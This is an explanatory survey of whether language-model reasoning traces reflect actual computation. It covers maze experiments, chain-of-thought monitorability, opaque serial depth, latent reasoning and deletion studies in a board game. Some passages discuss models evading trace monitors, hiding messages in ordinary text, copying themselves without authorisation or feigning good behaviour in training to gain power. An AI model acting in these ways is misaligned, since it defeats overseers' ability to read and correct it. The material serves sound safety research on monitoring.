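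The probabilities reveal the difference between $Q$ and $V$, but neither quantity by itself. This leaves room for many different rewards. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each unfinished text and zero to each finished one. Then, whenever a token takes the text from $s$ to $s'$, add $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. This is potential-based reward shaping. Working backwards from the finished texts gives

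$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s).$$

The two changes cancel in the first equation, so the policy stays exactly the same.

A two-step example makes this concrete. A model has to reach 28 and writes down one of two candidates, the product 40 × 14 / 20, which is 28, or the sum 40 + 14 − 20, which is 34. It then accepts or rejects that candidate, and if it rejects one, it answers with the other. The temperature is 1. One reward depends only on the answer. The other adds shaping, with $\Phi = 3$ for the text that contains the sum and zero for everything else:

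| Step | Outcome reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Write the product | 0 | 0 |
| Write the sum | 0 | 3 |
| Accept the product | 1 | 1 |
| Reject the product | 0 | 0 |
| Accept the sum | 0 | −3 |
| Reject the sum | 1 | −2 |

Under the outcome reward, the value after either candidate is $\ln(e^1 + e^0) \approx 1.31$, so the policy writes each half the time. The right verdict is worth 1 more than the wrong one, so its probability is $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. Under the shaped reward, the value after the sum is $\ln(e^{-2} + e^{-3}) \approx -1.69$. Adding the 3 points for writing the sum brings the total back to 1.31, and the right verdict is still worth 1 more than the wrong one. The two policies are identical, even though only the shaped reward gives 3 points for writing down a wrong candidate.

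Both rewards give the same total for every finished text, so in the ideal case we can infer from the probabilities how the policy ranks complete traces. We can't infer how it scores unfinished ones, and those are the scores that guide a search. Real models are further from the ideal because their probabilities also reflect what was common in their pretraining text. The argument covers only what can be inferred from behaviour. Evidence from inside the network might narrow the possibilities, and Xu and colleagues report a small set of neurons that carry estimates of value.

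### Models trained on the wrong traces

If a trace is just output that tends to come before right answers, it might help a model even when it describes no search for the answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small transformers, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. The training traces came from A\*, the search algorithm that Searchformer also learned from. A\* gives each cell two numbers, the length of the path to it from the start and an estimate of the distance left, and always explores the cell with the lowest sum. The traces record every operation with both numbers, so the text includes the evaluation that *Stream of Search* left implicit.

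Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a validator that replays a trace and rejects it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall. They then compared three training sets of 500,000 examples each. The first contained only mazes and their solutions. The second added the correct A\* trace for each maze. The third, which they call "swapped", paired each maze and its correct solution with the trace of an unrelated maze.

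They built training mazes in two ways. Wilson's algorithm produces mazes without loops, while the "Searchformer-style" method scatters walls at random and allows loops. The table gives the percentage of correct paths on four kinds of test maze, of which the first two have no loops:

| Training data | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solutions only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
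| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Training on traces helped greatly, but it made little difference whether the traces were about the right maze, except on Searchformer-style mazes, where irrelevant traces worked far better. The models trained on traces from other mazes never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, so they didn't find the path through the search in the text. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has to search in its trace because it can't do enough in its activations.

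When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller dataset, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They suggest that models benefit more from consistent traces than from correct ones. Trace length was also a poor guide to maze difficulty. For the Wilson-trained model, it closely followed the amount of work A\* needed on Wilson mazes (a rank correlation of 0.98) but not on Searchformer-style mazes (0.02).

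They conclude that nobody should read a trace as thought without separate evidence. A trace may work more like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not people can understand it. If it reads like reasoning, that may be because the training data contained similar text. They think it unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring and would rather have an independent system verify the solutions, though they don't rule out that traces can be meaningful.

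The experiments show that a trace can help without being a readable search, but they are weaker evidence about R1 or o1. The swapped models had no chance to learn a relevant trace, so their success doesn't show what a model does when it has one. The model trained on correct Wilson traces mostly wrote real searches. On Wilson mazes, 97.7% of its correct paths came with a fully valid trace, which is impressive because one illegal step in a trace of a thousand tokens or more counts as a failure. The share was lower on harder problems, falling from 87.9% on familiar lengths to 51.8% on the longest for a model trained on 50,000 mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model with eight billion parameters and report largely similar results.

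After further training with GRPO, the Wilson maze model trained on correct traces was more accurate, and its traces stayed valid. The Wilson model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy on Wilson mazes without writing any valid traces. The Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on its own kind of maze, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

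### The reply that empty steps lose on average

Defenders of outcome training can answer that the example with four traces is too small. Over thousands of groups, a check that catches errors will turn up in successful traces more often than one that doesn't, so training will favour it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made this argument precise. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer when the written reasoning is sound and complete, $\beta$ the chance when it isn't, and $p$ the share of traces with sound reasoning. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group approach

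$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, sound reasoning has a positive advantage on average and unsound reasoning a negative one.

The effect is larger when the problem depends more on sound reasoning. Suppose half the traces are sound. On a hard problem where sound traces succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%, the average advantages are +0.61 and −0.61. On an easy problem where the success rates are 98% and 95%, the advantages are only +0.08 and −0.08.

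Wen and colleagues also have evidence that this happens in practice. They compared a 32-billion-parameter outcome-trained model with its base model on AIME problems, and had another language model judge each trace several times. When they counted only right answers, the base model caught up given enough attempts. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead even with 1,024 attempts per problem.

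After 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. This would be expected if advantages shrink to zero on problems the model always solves. Wen and colleagues also accept that $\alpha$ may not exceed $\beta$ everywhere, since a base model can have biases that happen to produce right answers, and training would then reinforce the bad reasoning.

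The calculation also works for any other feature that correlates with success. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" with "long" to explain why traces grow during training, and suggest that this could cause overthinking on simple problems. Training can reinforce decoration in the same way. It will tend to remove an empty check that replaces real work, because that lowers the success rate, but a pure outcome reward doesn't penalize an empty check added to a trace that already does the work.

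The maze results are a harder case. The validator accepts a trace only if it reaches the goal and leads to the path the model gives, so every valid trace comes with a correct path, and $\alpha$ is clearly greater than $\beta$. Yet the figures for the Searchformer-style model imply that the share of outputs with a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39% during GRPO training, while the share with a correct path and an invalid trace rose from about 11% to 50%. This is probably because the update reinforces every trace that reaches the goal, valid or not, and invalid traces were easier for the network to produce reliably. A positive average advantage for valid traces therefore doesn't guarantee that they become more common.

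Even where the reply succeeds, it addresses only whether the text is a good argument for the answer, not what standard the model uses to choose between two unfinished attempts or whether anyone could change that standard. A model could also settle on an answer first and then write a sound derivation of it, and it would receive the same outcome reward as if the derivation had produced the answer.

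## The case that the trace is readable only where the model needs it

A model may well be able to settle on the answer to an easy question before it writes anything, and the trace may then play no part in finding it. The model can't do this for a hard enough question, because the network has too few layers to do the work in one pass. People who hold this view, which falls between the optimists' and the sceptics', accept that a trace leaves out much of the model's computation and claim only that long chains of reasoning must pass through it.

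### Necessity and propensity

The best-known statement of this position is "Chain of Thought Monitorability", whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks for which a model must think out loud (necessity) from tasks for which it merely tends to (propensity). In both cases, a monitor has something to read.

A transformer needs a written trace for some tasks because information flows upward through its layers, and a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as a written token. Suppose a task applies some rule to a number 10,000 times, and each result depends on the one before. Unless there is a shortcut, a network with 60 layers can't finish this in one pass, so it has to write down results along the way and read them back.

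A model's propensity to write out its reasoning is a weaker reason to expect a readable trace than a need to do so. A model may write "3 + 4 = 7" because people write such things, even though it could have produced the 7 directly. The line is still informative, but the model doesn't need to write it, and further training could remove the habit. Korbak (2025) gave a further reason for optimism in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, saying that models struggle to suppress information in their traces even when told to.

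The argument matters for safety because many dangerous projects seem to need long reasoning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the examples of a model that starts an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company and a model that behaves well in training to gain power later. A model might consider many such plans at once, but it would probably have to develop and revise one of them step by step. Sheffield and colleagues accept that some harmful acts need no such planning.

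*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a 2025 test by Scott Emmons and others on tasks that models could do well only with a trace. The models struggled to evade a monitor while still performing well. But transformers can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that fine-tuning a model to do so would eventually work.

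The argument shows that long serial computation passes through tokens, but not that the tokens mean what they appear to mean. The maze models trained on swapped traces often gave the right path after an invalid search, so either they didn't need the text or they used it in a way that no reader would guess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on pretraining to link the tokens to their apparent meaning. A model that has learned to predict human writing should use words roughly as people do, provided later training doesn't push it too hard in another direction. Most of the maze models had no such pretraining, but the one that did gave similar results.

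### Measuring what a model can do without text

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, to describe how much reasoning fits into one pass. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Depth measures only serial work, because operations that can run in parallel do not add to it. Counting layers also gives a rough idea, but it is unclear what should count as a layer in an unfamiliar design.

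They then mark the points in the computation that a person can read, usually the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent computation the model can perform without passing through one of these points:

$$\max_{u} \; \min_{C} \; \max_{P \in C} \; \text{length}(P).$$

Here $u$ is a readable point, $C$ is a circuit that computes it from earlier readable points, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. The definition takes a minimum because many circuits can compute the same function, and a needlessly long one would exaggerate the depth. It also limits the size of the circuit, because otherwise a giant lookup table could replace any computation and every network would look shallow.

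Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For example, a tiny network might have one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, because each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a simple function. The second takes 4, because each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). The output takes 3, for a multiplication and the same paired addition. The upper bound is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

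The same accounting gives upper bounds from 4,490 steps for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models to 11,662 for the largest, at their maximum text lengths. For the largest, the bound is $11322 + 20 \log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens, the computation can contain a chain of more than 11 million steps, though no stretch between one token and the next can exceed the bound.

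Other designs remove this limit by carrying unreadable information from one step to the next. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the number of values in each activation vector and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps:

| Design | Unreadable information carried forward | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | None that returns to lower layers | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
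| Recurrent network | A state updated at every token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Latent chain of thought | Final activations, fed back in place of a token | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Persistent unreadable memory | Activations stored between queries | No bound in these terms |

A theoretical result about search also supports the idea that extended planning needs a trace. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve the general problem of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions over many steps. But the result applies as problems grow without limit, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether a depth of 11,662 is enough for a particular plan.

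### What counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' approach depends on which points are marked as readable, and they leave that to the user's judgment. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, propose a fixed rule. Text counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions. First, pretraining initially taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point. Second, the model can still output only tokens whose meanings come from that pretraining. Third, nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its activations. The rule also excludes designs in which training sends gradients (the signals that adjust a network's weights) back through the token itself.

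A developer can apply this rule before training begins, using only the design and the training plan. But it ignores what ordinary training does to the text. If reinforcement learning turns a trace into gibberish, the trace still counts as a readable bottleneck. Low depth under this rule therefore means that long reasoning has to go through a channel that started as language, and someone still has to check whether that channel remains legible.

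For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and text length $S$, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right).$$

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives a depth of 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Sheffield and colleagues' more careful count is 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same model is 4,490, more than twice as high, mainly because Sheffield and colleagues allow each operation to do more and fit the operations together more tightly. The two methods count differently, so depths are comparable only if they were calculated with the same one.

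Depth can also come from work that has little to do with reasoning. In the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 steps come from a routine that repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure, because such a routine can't hold a hidden plan.

Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training budgets keep growing as they have, depth would double only every three to four years. A design change could increase it much faster. Looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing a token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. A model that took 1,000 latent steps would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass.

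Some of this may already have happened. The traces of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, are substantially less monitorable than those of its predecessors, and some reports suggest that the model uses loops. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues say Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but that it is unclear why its traces are less monitorable.

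### DiffusionGemma and the choice of what to count

Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much it can matter which points are marked as readable. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until it settles, instead of writing one token after another. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that mixes its current guesses. If it gives "red" a probability of 60% and "blue" 40%, the vector blends the two words' internal representations in those proportions. A person can read the tokens directly, but reading the vectors takes further work.

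Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated upper bounds on the model's opaque serial depth. If the intermediate states are unreadable, the opaque chain runs through all 48 revisions and the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 of the matching Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the chain ends at each revision and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The first bound is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

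To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues limited what the vectors could carry. They kept only the guesses with a probability above 3%, or only the eight most likely at each position, and flattened the rest. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science under either limit. Even at the first revision, more than 85% of the guesses above 3% matched or resembled a word that ended up at that position or within ten places of it. The eight most likely guesses included many unexplained tokens late in the process. These are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

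Engels and colleagues conclude that the intermediate states are largely readable. Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because blends of words never appeared in pretraining and so fail their rule. Even the restricted version of the model passes such blends forward. The two groups disagree partly because their purposes differ. Engels and colleagues tested one finished model, and they warn that a different design, or much more outcome-based training, could make the vectors opaque. Developers would apply Sheffield and colleagues' rule before training, when there is no finished model to test.

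A reader can also understand each state without being able to follow the process. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At the third revision, its guesses were an even mixture of two texts, one with a two-digit answer (most likely 12) and one with a single-digit answer. It then settled on 9, and after filling in the reasoning it changed the answer to 8, which is correct. Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search, a procedure that keeps several partial texts and drops the weaker ones, but they have seen the model do this only to decide on spacing, not to weigh different ideas.

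In another case, the final text left out a step that the model needed. The task was to continue a number sequence but replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms and then replaced it, so the 3 appears only in the intermediate versions of the text. Still, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4 in standard monitoring tests. This may be partly because it writes long answers as several blocks, in order.

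### Broad searches need little depth

The necessity argument applies much more to long searches than to broad ones. If a network scores 1,024 candidates in parallel, it can find the best one in only ten rounds of paired comparisons, and doubling the number of candidates adds one round. Language models already do something like this with every token. At the end of each pass, Gemma 3 1B has a score for each of 262,144 possible tokens, and by Sheffield and colleagues' count, finding the highest takes 18 of the pass's 1,954 steps.

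Looking further ahead also requires little network depth at first. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 100,000 sequences, and 17 rounds of comparison are enough to find the best. But the network would need room to represent and score every sequence, and at 20 steps there would be $10^{20}$ of them. A model that can't hold them all at once has to explore some and use the results to choose where to search next, which takes serial work.

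So a model with low opaque serial depth can still do a lot of hidden search. It might consider hundreds of approaches to a proof in one pass, discard nearly all of them and write out only the three most promising. Its trace would accurately show how it compared those three, but not the discarded candidates or the standard it used to eliminate them. The Countdown example with the numbers 20, 14 and 40 has so few combinations that we can't conclude from the argument that the search took place in the trace.

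Some evidence suggests that models use parallel work. Engels and colleagues cite findings that recent models do more multi-step factual reasoning in a single pass, and that models answering mathematics questions without a trace can do better if they get meaningless filler tokens first. These tokens carry no intermediate results, so they give the model more room for parallel work without adding serial depth.

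Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking a second quantity, the total computation in any system whose parts exchange information without readable text. This quantity is already large in ordinary models, because a single pass over a long text does a lot of parallel work, and it grows much faster than depth. It would increase sharply if many models began to communicate through activations.

### A search inside a looped model

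A model with enough hidden depth may be able to search without writing any text. Latent reasoning is multi-step computation done in activations rather than in written tokens. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) looked for search in Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn passes its input through two layers, repeats a block of four layers as often as the user chooses, and ends with two more. With 30 repetitions, the input goes through 124 layers, although the network contains only eight.

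Huginn's training varied the number of repetitions, so its last two layers can turn the state after any repetition into an answer. Cui and Ye used this to record how the model's preferences among answers developed. They wrote 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each and ran each question with the options in 25 orders. One question says that starfish are not fish and asks what they are. Huginn began with no clear preference, moved to "fish" and then switched to the correct "echinoderm".

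Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three repetitions and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of instances. In 72% of these switches, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. That is well above the 25% chance rate they use, and also well above one third, which is probably the fairer comparison because their figures for the three wrong answers add up to 100%.

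Huginn also explored for longer on harder questions. Cui and Ye replaced the plausible wrong answers with obviously unrelated ones and measured how long Huginn's preferences kept changing. They report in their summary that the change shortened exploration by 54%, but in their detailed results the harder versions took 54% more steps, which would make the easier ones only about 35% shorter. When no option was correct, its preferences never settled.

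It is less certain that this is a search in the full sense. The question supplied the candidates, and their probabilities may rise and fall because evidence builds up at different speeds, without the model ever evaluating an option and rejecting it. Instances with backtracking were 34% more accurate than the rest, but that doesn't show that backtracking caused the difference, and only 52% of switches ended at the correct answer. Even if this is a search, the recording shows which option is ahead but not the criterion that put it ahead.

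Still, the result fits the necessity argument fairly well, because extra hidden depth let Huginn do something like trial and revision without writing text. The result also shows that hidden reasoning can sometimes be read, although Huginn is an easy case because its training made every intermediate state decodable.

### Reading latent reasoning

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two other methods, Coconut and CODI, which feed activations back into the model in place of written reasoning steps. They trained small models with each method, using six latent steps per problem.

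Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the models needed their latent steps by cutting them short and forcing an answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answers rarely changed, even with no latent steps. This casts doubt on the earlier explanation that Coconut succeeds on such puzzles by searching many paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer immediately, with written reasoning or with latent reasoning, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning had almost no advantage over answering immediately, so the earlier gains probably came from the training. The model might still search while it reads the question, but it does not need to search during the latent steps.

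On school arithmetic the latent steps did matter, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode them. In one problem, someone completes three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model must find the total time. The standard solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. For each problem, they translated each latent step into its ten closest words or numbers and looked for the quantities from the standard solution in the right order. They found a complete standard solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and in 24% to 36% of wrongly answered ones. They found solutions to unrelated problems at most 8% of the time.

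The search behind those figures could take starting numbers from the question. When those numbers also had to appear in the latent steps, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, so these models mostly store results rather than whole equations.

A second method doesn't require a known solution. It proposes a candidate calculation for a latent step, changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes as that calculation predicts. For the most readable model, this produced a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three.

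Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded solutions from the models' hidden steps, but they don't claim that the models use those solutions. The models had also learned from written solutions, which may be why their hidden steps look like those solutions. A model that developed latent reasoning without such examples might be much harder to read. An arithmetic solution also has one path and no rejected candidates, so decoding it is easier than decoding a search.

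### Separate evidence for each link

Even if a task forces a model to reason in its trace, a monitor may misjudge what it reads. Li and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test each link between the model and the monitor separately. In one of their examples, from the study of security flaws, a model wrongly claimed that special characters inside a piece of text would make a program set aside too little memory. The memory is sufficient because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same character. All three language models on the jury accepted the claim, even though they had the code and a reference answer. The jury graded analyses from three models and marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

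The information was accessible. An independent expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the jury scored about 0.15. The monitor was the weak point, so more faithful traces would not have fixed the jury's low agreement.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing a model should list the links it depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. They apply this to an imaginary university that wants to know whether a tutoring model gives in to false claims of authority. Based on their own hint study, the university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but it could not show students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer, because nothing established that the trace matched the computation.

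The link from the trace to the answer is labeled "assumed". The necessity argument can't establish it here, because nobody has shown that the model needs a trace to answer these multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues suggest testing the link by editing traces or cutting them short to see whether the answers change.

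## Whether the written branches decide the choice

Experimenters can test whether a passage in a trace influences the answer by cutting it, but they have to know which option the passage is about. This is fairly easy to tell in a board game, where every option has coordinates, but hard in an essay. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a game called four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. The game is probably much rarer online than chess, so models are less likely to be recalling good moves from their training data.

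Chen and colleagues held a tournament among 27 models, counting a model twice if it played at two levels of reasoning effort. Thirteen of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which return complete traces and produced 9,696 of them.

### From a trace to a tree

A judge model, GPT-5, turned each trace into a search tree. The first level of the tree contains the moves the model considers making now, the second the opponent's replies, and the third the model's answers to those replies. Each level is one ply, a single move by one player. Suppose a trace considers the square (2,4), names two possible replies, and then mentions (0,3) without looking further. Its tree has two branches, one with two replies and one with none.

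The judge had to include only moves that the model named in the trace as possibilities. This takes some understanding of the text, because models also list coordinates when they describe the board. A simple program that collected every coordinate found 18.1 per trace, while a human annotator found 6.3 moves under consideration. On 140 traces that the annotator transcribed by hand, the judge's trees scored 0.956 for similarity to the annotator's, where 1 means identical. A quarter of the judge's trees contained an error, usually a single move. The judge was less reliable at greater depth, but it added about as many deep moves as it missed.

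The trees were shallow. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies across the models, and no model averaged more than 3.48. Earlier research put the figure for human players of the same game at 4 to 6 plies, rising with expertise. The comparison is rough because researchers inferred the human figure from players' moves rather than from written reasoning.

Models with larger search trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had larger trees and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium, which Chen and colleagues regard as causal evidence that search improves play. But the extra text may also have helped the model read the board correctly. When they separated the breadth of search (the number of first moves considered) from its depth, only breadth predicted a model's win rate. This result is tentative because there were only 14 data points and the models that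 searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply.

### Which values reach the decision

Deep positions matter to a conventional chess engine because it carries their values back up the tree. The standard rule for this is minimax backup. Here $h$ is the heuristic that scores a single position, and $s'$ is any position that follows $s$ in the tree:

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{on the engine's own turn} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{on the other side's turn} \\ h(s) & \text{at the end of a line.} \end{cases}$$

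Suppose a model is considering two moves. Move A leads to a position worth 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to 1. Move B leads to a position worth 3, and the best reply reduces it to 2.

| Move | Value at once | Value after the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

A shallow chooser looks only at the first column and plays A, while a full-tree chooser looks at the second and plays B. If a model writes out both replies and then plays A, it did not choose its move by the search it wrote out.

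Chen and colleagues fitted both kinds of chooser to each model's actual moves. Their heuristic counted features such as pieces near the centre and unblocked rows of three, and the fitting adjusted each feature's weight. Each chooser gives a move $i$ the probability $e^{V_i} / \sum_j e^{V_j}$. In the example, the shallow chooser gives A a probability of 88% and the full-tree chooser gives it 27%. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the move the model played. If the model plays A, the penalty is 0.13 for the shallow chooser and 1.31 for the full-tree chooser. The chooser with the lower average penalty fits better.

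The shallow chooser fitted better for all 13 models with enough usable trees. On the 1,748 turns where the two choosers disagreed and one of them was right, the shallow one was right 1,236 times. Chen and colleagues also tried a compromise that gives the deeper values a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In the example, A is then worth $5 - 4\gamma$ and B is worth $3 - \gamma$, so this chooser switches to B only when $\gamma$ exceeds two thirds. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. In the earlier research on human players, by contrast, a tree search predicted their moves better than a shallow rule.

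One possible explanation is that the heuristic, which came from that research, is misleading in deep positions. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the fits with a more generic set of 15 features. The shallow chooser still fitted better for every model, but $\gamma$ was no longer negligible for some of them. It was 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and 0.21 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at high and medium effort. Written replies may have some influence on those models.

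The shape of the trees may also put the full-tree chooser at a disadvantage. The annotated sample contained 800 first moves and only 186 replies, so at least three quarters of the first moves had no reply. Suppose the trace in the example also mentions a move C, worth 4 at once, with no reply from the opponent. Minimax backup leaves C at 4 while reducing A to 1 and B to 2, so the full-tree chooser picks C, the only move whose replies the model didn't consider. A sensible player would be more suspicious of C. The poor fit of strict minimax therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses the replies in some other way.

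"Shallow" also describes only the written tree. The heuristic counts the opponent's threats, such as three in an open row, which would win next turn, so it can account for an opponent's reply that the written tree omits. Models whose moves suggested more concern for the opponent's threats, relative to their own, won more often. The network may therefore be using some foresight that it doesn't write out.

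The trees help predict the moves, since every tree-based chooser did better than one that ignored the trace and considered all legal moves. The improvement was greatest for models that considered only a few options, because the choice had to come from a short list. For those models, whether a move is chosen depends largely on whether it gets onto the list, and the tree doesn't show how a move got there.

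### Deleting a branch

The evidence so far is correlational, and a model might have made the same moves without its trace. Chen and colleagues tested directly whether the trace affects the move in three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of the trace with its role, the first move it concerned and the depth of any simulated moves. The researchers then removed selected paragraphs, closed the reasoning and had the tested model give its move without further reasoning.

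They always removed the paragraphs that announce the decision, because otherwise the model could simply repeat it. Removing only those changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when they removed more:

| What the experimenters also removed | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole branch of the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
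| The same, with first-step paragraphs restored | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, with paragraphs on the opponent's replies restored too | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Whole branch of the largest rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

This is good evidence that the trace affects the choice in a third or more of turns. The model, the board and the instructions stayed the same, and only the text changed. Damage to the text in general can't explain the result, since removing a large branch about some other move had almost no effect.

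The second row is the evidence against deep lookahead. "First-step" paragraphs simulate only the model's own immediate move. Restoring them brought back the original choice nearly every time, even though the lines of play that followed were still missing. Restoring the opponent's replies as well changed this rate by at most 2.1 percentage points, about as much as the rates varied when the experimenters did the same to a rejected branch.

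The deep paragraphs may still have had an indirect effect. Suppose the model proposes a move, works through two replies and concludes that the move is strong. The conclusion mentions only the first move, so it may count as a first-step paragraph and be restored with the others. The model could then keep its choice because of a verdict it reached by looking ahead. The experiment shows that the deeper analysis adds little once such a verdict is in the text, but it doesn't rule out that the analysis helped produce the verdict. A more direct test would alter a reply before the model writes its verdict, for example by making a safe line lose, and then let the model continue.

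The fitted choosers partly fill this gap. If deep analysis had regularly shaped the verdicts, the moves should have followed the deep values more closely than they did. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a fairly strong case that these models made little use of their written lookahead in this game.

Deleting a branch also removes both the move and its evaluation, so it can't distinguish a model that weighs what it has written about each move from one that tends to pick whichever move the text discusses favourably. Removing a rejected branch has almost no effect on the choice, but this doesn't show that the model never weighed that branch, since any consistent chooser would make the same choice without an option it had rejected.

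With every paragraph about its chosen move removed, the third model still made that move about 40% of the time, and the first model did so 68% of the time. The prompt still contained the board and the opening part of the trace, where models scan for threats. A model may also have settled on its move before exploring any branches.

### Why deep branches might go unused

Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations, which could all be partly true. The network may be bad at carrying values back through a tree when the relevant numbers are scattered over thousands of words. It may have learned a different rule, such as responding to the most obvious threat. Or its predictions may be too unreliable to use. A model that often gets the board position wrong after three moves would do better to ignore what it wrote about the fourth, although writing those deeper lines is then wasteful.

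They also point out that deliberation takes people time and effort, whereas a language model is under no comparable pressure to drop deliberation that doesn't inform its choice. This fits the sceptics' point that outcome training rewards an empty check as much as the useful steps around it.

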